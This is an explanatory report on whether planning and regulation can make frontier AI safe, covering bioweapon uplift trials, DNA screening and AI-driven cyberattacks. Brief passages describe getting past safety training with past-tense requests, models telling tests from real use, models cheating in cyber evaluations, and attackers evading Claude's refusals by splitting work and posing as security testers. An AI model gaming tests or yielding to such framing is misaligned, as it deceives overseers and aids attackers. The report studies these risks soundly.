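# Can planning and regulation make advanced AI safe? Misuse, bias and the means of preventing them

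## The claim and its terms

AI safety is the field that studies how artificial intelligence causes harm and how to prevent it. Much of the policy in this field rests on the claim that people can make highly capable AI safe if they plan for its dangers and governments regulate the companies that build it. Researchers, company heads and ministers hold versions of this claim, usually without saying what would have to be true for planning and regulation to work.

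### Where the claim comes from

The best-known early wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference at Asilomar, California, that January. The institute is a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. Under principle 20, advanced AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources", since it could profoundly change life on this planet. Principle 21 calls for efforts to address risks, especially catastrophic ones, in proportion to their expected impact. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles.

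The 23 principles include no call for a regulator. The part of the claim about regulation came six months later, when Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, wrote that aspirational principles were not enough unless people put them into practice. They observed that governments have typically regulated food, medicines, cars and airlines only after something went wrong, and that many people would rather not wait for that to happen with AI. Their proposal was modest. They wanted officials to understand the technology first, and they acknowledged some researchers' worry that regulation would stifle innovation and help companies overseas.

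The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) repeated the Asilomar sentence and added that "this level of planning and management is not happening". The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols. The signatories also asked governments for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures within a week, including Elon Musk's, and the total later passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Bengio founded Mila, an AI institute in Quebec,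 and later chaired the International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit.

The Asilomar approach is still in use. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reproduces the principles in a resolution. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, published by Berke, Herzog and colleagues in June 2026, presents a separate set that followed a conference at the same site. The Future of Life Institute itself has moved to a harder position, calling since September 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely.

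### Five conditions

The Asilomar sentence is a norm about what people ought to do, while the claim that plans and regulation will make AI safe is a prediction. Someone can accept the norm and doubt the prediction, just as people plan for hurricanes without expecting to stop them. For the prediction to come true, five conditions must be met.

1. Someone foresees the danger.
2. Someone can measure it, well enough to tell a model that poses the danger from one that does not.
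3. A safeguard exists that reduces it, a safeguard being any measure that lowers the chance or the severity of harm.
4. Everyone able to build such a system applies the safeguard.
5. All this happens in time.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with each of these measures. Testers cannot list all the ways a model might fail. For example, researchers got past one kind of safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up in the test. Safeguards have improved, but determined attackers still often get through. A company that holds back a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. A major law usually takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month.

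How much a failure matters depends on the harm. If nine developers in ten apply a good safeguard, this greatly reduces a harm that grows with the number of careless developers, but it may do very little to prevent a disaster that a single careless release can cause. The claim can therefore hold for one danger and fail for another. Later sections test the conditions against particular harms, safeguards and laws.

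### What a frontier model is and how people get access to it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and analysing images, while a narrow system does one. The models that qualify as frontier change over time. GPT-4 marked the frontier in the 2023 letter but is now far behind it.

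Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what output follows from a given input. Developers set the weights with an algorithm rather than by hand. They first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. Then, in pretraining, the algorithm runs through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. With text, an error is a poor prediction of what comes next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

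The result is a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine in post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. So some of a model's most useful and most dangerous skills come from the same stage as its training to refuse harmful requests.

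Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small. But the abilities can spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

A developer need not release a finished model to the public. In August 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discussed an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5. Developers release other models in stages. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to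 assess it, then opened it to everyone in July 2026.

Most people use frontier models on the developer's servers, through an app or an interface that lets other software send requests. Because the company keeps the weights, it can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, close accounts, fix a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model.

With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them, outside the developer's control. Users can train the refusals out of their copy and use it unobserved, and no one can recall the copies already in circulation. Open-weight is not the same as open source, since developers usually keep the training data and code private. Open weights also let researchers examine the model directly, hospitals keep patients' data on their own computers, and small groups adapt a model to a language that large companies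 neglect. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A safeguard that depends on the developer's servers may therefore be useful only for a short time, unless open-weight developers find a substitute. Thieves could shorten that time further by stealing a closed model's weights, though no case had been publicly confirmed by December 2025.

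### What "safe" means

Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. They define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Because "unlikely" needs a threshold, this report uses "safe" to mean that the risk stays below a stated level, not that it is zero.

The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people then counts the same as ten certain deaths a year. Many people would treat the rare catastrophe as worse, so someone setting a level has to decide whether to give it extra weight.

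By this definition a safe system can still hurt people. Linford (2026), in *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for broad access to AI. People can disagree with Altman about how much harm to accept, but anyone who wants the technology has to accept some. The harder issue is who decides how much. At present it is largely the developers, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking developers' decisions about acceptable risk before a release. Some companies consider only marginal risk, meaning what a new model adds to the risk from existing models and tools, so the total risk can rise even when each addition looks acceptable.

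A stated level of risk is also no use without grounds for believing that the actual risk is below it. The 2023 letter conflated the level with the standard of proof. It asked for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is a standard of proof, and supported this in a footnote with a principle against "unreasonable safety risk", which is a level. The two are separate because a model's risk might be low even if nobody can demonstrate it, or well documented but far too high.

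### Misuse, malfunction and bias

Consider a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for a recruiter.

The recruiter might instruct the tool to reject everyone with a foreign-sounding name. If the tool does so, the harm comes from the recruiter's request. This is misuse, meaning harm caused by a person or organisation deliberately using an AI system for a harmful end.

Suppose instead that the recruiter asks for an honest summary of each applicant, and one summary includes a fraud conviction that never happened. This is a malfunction, meaning harm that arises because the system fails or acts in ways that neither its maker nor its user wanted.

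In a third case, every summary is accurate and the recruiter means well, but the tool ranks women slightly below equally qualified men. Nobody intended this, and each ranking may look reasonable on its own, so the pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants. This is an example of bias, which means a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how an AI system treats or portrays groups of people.

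Bias of this sort would also fit the definition of a malfunction, and Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, classified it as one. There are good reasons to treat it separately. A court record can show that an invented conviction is false, but to call a difference in ranking biased, someone must first decide which differences the job justifies, and Bengio (2025) noted that fairness has no universally agreed definition. Making the tool faithful to its data is not enough to remove bias either, because the data may record decades of unfair hiring. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024), a catalogue of what can go wrong with general-purpose AI, also includes cases in which a model's outputs are more biased than its data.

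Whether a case counts as bias or misuse can depend on what people know. If a recruiter notices that a hiring tool marks women down and keeps using it for that reason, the case becomes one of misuse.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is what "misuse" means here, and covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Under malfunctions they put unreliable output and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across a society, even where no one abuses it and nothing breaks; their examples are disruption of the labour market and the weakening of people's ability to make their own choices. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from the most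 capable models.)

Bias is missing from that list. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) covered it and predicted that it would remain a major challenge for the foreseeable future, and the full edition of January 2025 gave it a section. The 2026 edition left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. This was a decision about scope, made partly so that the report would complement a United Nations panel with a wider remit, and not a finding that the problem of bias had been solved. The omission does touch on a dispute over whether bias belongs to safety research at all, which a later section discusses.

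### The evidence dilemma

Planners and regulators have to choose when to act, a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work. If it waits for proof, people may suffer harm that rules could have prevented.

There are already examples of both sides of the dilemma. Some governments decide which models need extra precautions by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers then learned to get better results by using more computing power while a model is answering, which such a threshold does not count. The first full report illustrates the risk of waiting. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before the report was published in January, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that included a breakthrough on a reasoning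 test. Bengio, the report's chair, added a note acknowledging that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought this out of reach.

A legislature can repeal a bad rule, though slowly, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. This favours acting early against dangers that a single release could create, and being patient where harm builds up gradually and visibly.

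A popular way round the dilemma is to agree now on what to do if a certain sign of danger appears. Companies' safety frameworks, the published documents on how they will find and limit severe risks, mostly use conditional rules of this kind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another in November 2026. Laboratories would adopt common limits on their models, based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone.

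Conditional rules need less foresight about timing, but they depend heavily on measurement. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a model could gain dangerous skills in the second stage of training while its loss stayed the same. Direct tests of ability also have problems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November that the skills models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

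## Biological and chemical weapons

A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism or a toxin made by one, and a chemical weapon spreads a poisonous substance. Attacks with either are rare, but a single successful one could kill a great many people. Because there are so few attacks, researchers can't measure what AI adds to the danger by counting cases, as they might with fraud. Most of the evidence comes from tests of models and of the people using them.

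### Where a model could help

Someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon has to know what to make and how to make it. They also need materials, equipment, hands-on skill, a way to produce enough without ruining the product or hurting themselves, and a means of delivery. Much of the hands-on skill is tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people learn by practice or by watching someone else and find hard to put into words.

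A language model helps most directly with knowledge. It can explain published research, draft a plan and suggest why an attempt failed. It can also help with hands-on work, since a beginner can photograph a failed attempt and ask about it. Production and delivery also depend partly on know-how. A model helps least with obtaining materials, because the buyer still needs a willing supplier.

How much a model's help with one stage matters depends on how the stages combine. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has four independent stages and a one-in-ten chance of getting through each. The chance of overall success is then one in 10,000. A model that removes one stage raises it to one in 1,000, which is still unlikely but ten times the original chance. The change hardly matters if only ten people ever try, but if 10,000 try, the expected number of successes rises from one to ten.

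### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Researchers often express uplift as the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no effect.

The cheapest method is to give the model a question-and-answer test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test or LAB-Bench. Leading models already beat experts on several of these tests. Developers can run them on every new model, and a very poor score is some reassurance, but a high score is harder to interpret. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong.

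In an expert comparison, specialists use the model on a demanding problem, and other specialists grade the result or estimate how long the work would have taken without the model. This can show whether a model has good scientific judgement, which a list of questions mostly can't. However, the groups are small, the result is usually a written plan, and the time saved is a grader's guess unless a second group does the same work without the model.

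A randomised trial supplies that second group. Researchers randomly assign people to work with either the model and the internet or the internet alone, so any difference in success comes from the model or from chance. This is the only one of these methods that measures uplift directly, but it is slow and expensive, and researchers have to use safe stand-ins for the dangerous task. Before 2026, most public studies of this kind covered only planning on paper. The few laboratory studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

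### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and half from biological fields. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

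The five tasks were accurate use of a pipette, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and measuring RNA. Together they stood in for the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. The AI group used the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (models that detect and block harmful requests) switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

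The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether participants completed all the core tasks of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Almost nobody in either group did.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core set, all participants | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 |

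The 95% confidence interval for the core set, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half. In cell culture, the AI group's lead narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants but met it among those who attended regularly. The second result deserves less weight because people who drop out can differ between the groups. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. No other task showed a significant difference.

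After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio was above 1. When they split four of the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. The effect seems to me consistent enough to take seriously, though too small for alarm. Because the pooled analysis wasn't planned in advance, it is weaker evidence than a planned one would have been.

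Participants' experience is consistent with AI having a modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for cloning. In cell culture, heavier users of the models did no better than light users.

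### Why the result does not settle the matter for current models

Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The trial was too small for the rates that occurred, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a quarter of novices to complete the core set, but it does little to show that the models had no effect.

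The models have also changed. The trial began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived only partway through. Some failures were errors in sequence analysis, which Hong and colleagues say newer specialised tools have already reduced. People are also getting more practice with AI. The researchers warn against reading their result as a worst case.

Success was also easier in the trial than it would be in reality because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. Repeating the trial with current models would help, but new models can appear before a trial's results are published: Hong and colleagues finished in August 2025 and published in February 2026, while Anthropic went from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 in about ten weeks.

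### How developers have judged their own models

Developers therefore decide on incomplete evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with such safeguards in May. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that, in internal tests, the model had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than its predecessors. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes trials of how much the model helped participants, along with expert testing and virology questions. After these tests, the company still could not rule out the level of help that its policy treated as dangerous. Doubt about the danger was enough to trigger the safeguards, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

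Anthropic now uses two levels to describe a model's ability to help make chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back projects to make novel ones. The remaining risk depends on the safeguards around the model. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had probably reached CB-1, but called the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

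Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that had counted against rating that model CB-2. Anthropic had held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for its Fable models.

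Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. In its expert exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants thought that without the model the task would have been impossible in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was.

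Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, agrees with the decision but doubts the method. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he expects that someone will eventually find a way round the models' weaknesses and produce a step change. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance", he writes. He also asks what score would have triggered the threshold, a fair question given that nearly every score rose without changing the verdict. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic rewrote the definition of the threshold, CB-2, in 2026 and called the change a clarification.

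An outside review by MCNAIR found that the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on the model's failures of judgement in exercises with human testers. If those failures keep a model below the CB-2 threshold, better prompting, or a team that supplies the missing judgement, could matter more than a small gain in test scores.

Caution can hinder legitimate science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but still barred sensitive work such as virology.

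### The case that skill and materials are the real barrier

Sceptics can find considerable support in the laboratory trial. About 95% of the AI group failed to finish the core set, even though participants had free materials, a working laboratory and models without classifiers. Models that beat experts on written questions did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. If a lack of hands-on skill and materials stops nearly everyone, better answers from models may change little, and governments would do better to guard the materials.

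Tacit skill may be less of a barrier than people assumed, at least for some techniques, which would weaken part of this argument. Experts had expected novices to find cell culture hard because it depends heavily on tacit skill, yet more than half of the group without AI succeeded at it. Cell culture was also the task with the clearest sign that the models helped.

The argument also concerns beginners, whereas a trained biologist already has the skill and often the materials, and may lack only specialist knowledge from a neighbouring field. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. This doesn't establish that anyone was building a weapon or that Claude helped them much, but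 it does show why the results of a trial with novices can't be applied to everyone. The sceptics have a stronger case about materials, which no model can supply, but materials remain a barrier only if sellers check what they sell and to whom.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA made to a chosen sequence, or print it themselves on a benchtop machine. To screen orders, the supplier compares each one with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight model with its refusals removed, but it does not address chemical weapons.

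*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces voluntary screening of DNA orders to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private organisations developed screening software for DNA companies. In April 2024 the White House made federal research funding conditional on buying synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework.

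The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) sets out its terms. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA sequence) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

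The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy without Congress. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by *Science*, collected reactions from American biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but questioned whether NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter organisms without ordering DNA from scratch. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

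Two bills in Congress would cover private buyers, but neither has become law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. According to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026), it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers. The House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee in August (Policy Soup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to pass a merged bill early in its next term, including tests of whether screening software can catch sequences designed by AI. Major American suppliers support a law for the whole market because firms that screen carefully now compete with firms that avoid the expense of screening.

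A buyer refused in one country may try another, so screening abroad matters too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers. They write for Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund the laboratory trial. Up to a fifth of suppliers might still not screen, so the plan also depends on keeping would-be attackers unsure which ones.

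## Cyberattacks

Unlike biological attacks, cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can study real cases as well as tests. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, but notes that the cost is hard to estimate.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder first needs a way in, such as a stolen password, an employee who opens the wrong file, or a flaw in a program. Such a flaw is called a vulnerability, and the code that uses it to gain access is called an exploit. The software's maker repairs the flaw by issuing a patch, which every user then has to install. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, and an N-day is one that is public but that many users haven't patched.

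Once inside a network, an intruder usually controls a single machine or an ordinary user's account. They have to gain more access rights and move through it until they reach something valuable. Then they copy data out, lock it for ransom or transfer money.

AI can save labour at almost every stage of an attack. Finding a flaw means reading a lot of code carefully, and many copies of a model can read different files at once. Writing an exploit can take an expert weeks. Inside a network, much of the work is tedious, such as working out which of ten thousand stolen documents matter. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools and takes many steps without a person directing each one, can do this on several networks at the same time. AI helps less with laundering stolen money. Attackers also avoid most of the physical obstacles that held back the novices in the biology trial, since an exploit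 needs no supplies and they can find out almost immediately whether it works.

### How well models find and exploit flaws

Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Organisers can calculate such a percentage only if they know how many vulnerabilities the software contains. Nobody knows this for most software, so later studies have counted the vulnerabilities a model finds or tested what it can do with one.

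In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's new model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. They gave the model a program's source code in a sealed environment and asked it to look for flaws, usually with no further help. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

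The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. They made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for just under $20,000 and got several dozen other findings. A fairer estimate is therefore a few hundred dollars per finding, which is still very cheap compared with a specialist's time.

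The larger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. These ranges were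 easier than a well-defended network because, as AISI acknowledged, they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results.

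AI's cyber capabilities have repeatedly grown faster than testers expected. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. The scores warrant some caution because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

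### Why Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders first

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's testers worried most about its ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks. Anthropic had foreseen and measured this danger, but had no safeguard it trusted to prevent misuse by the public. It therefore restricted access to the model, hoping that defenders would repair the most important software before similar models became widely available.

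The programme, Project Glasswing, began with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several other large organisations. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

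Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that in the first weeks the partners together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. One bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

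Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code and often depend on volunteers. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated high or critical in severity. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved one of those ratings, so the model often overstated how serious a flaw was.

Repairs went much more slowly. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company pointed out that it was early in the usual 90-day repair period and that many more patches should follow. Its later count only modestly supports that expectation. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidate flaws of all severities and reported 5,087, of which maintainers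 had patched 629, or about 12%. Anthropic sent some of the reports without an independent check, so a few of the unpatched flaws may be false alarms.

Companies that repair their own code can patch it faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a less capable public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The main shortage is of people to check reports and write patches for software that nobody pays them to maintain.

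The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without details. Mozilla's figures are some evidence against his first point, although the two searches covered different versions of Firefox and Mozilla may have looked harder the second time. Anthropic has since published some details in a ledger of its reports, which outsiders can partly check. VulnCheck, a security company, found that the ledger included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Schneier also complains about the small number of patches, and that complaint still holds.

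The defenders' head start was also short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's ranges within weeks of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, seven months after Glasswing began. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, a June model, on three new ranges, though neither completed the hardest one. Restricting Mythos gave large software makers useful time but gave the volunteers far too little.

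### Attacks that people have carried out with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on organisations. The group targeted roughly 30, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. People chose the targets, built the system that directed the agent, and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve a move from exploring a network to breaking in. The agent looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, and Anthropic estimated that it did 80 to 90% of the work.

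The attackers got round Claude's refusals by splitting the operation into harmless-looking tasks and telling it that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had the logs but also an interest in how the story looked. Even so, the case shows that an agent could do most of the work in a real espionage campaign well before Mythos existed.

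Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers combine hacking software, originally developed by security testers, with cheap open-weight models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The agency noted that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. This fits the NCSC's view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is changing the speed and scale of attacks more than attackers' goals.

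The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 is harder to classify. Binance put the loss at $6.34 billion and has replenished 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* attributes the theft to North Korean hackers, who began in June. They compromised two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers, and nine days later they took the money.

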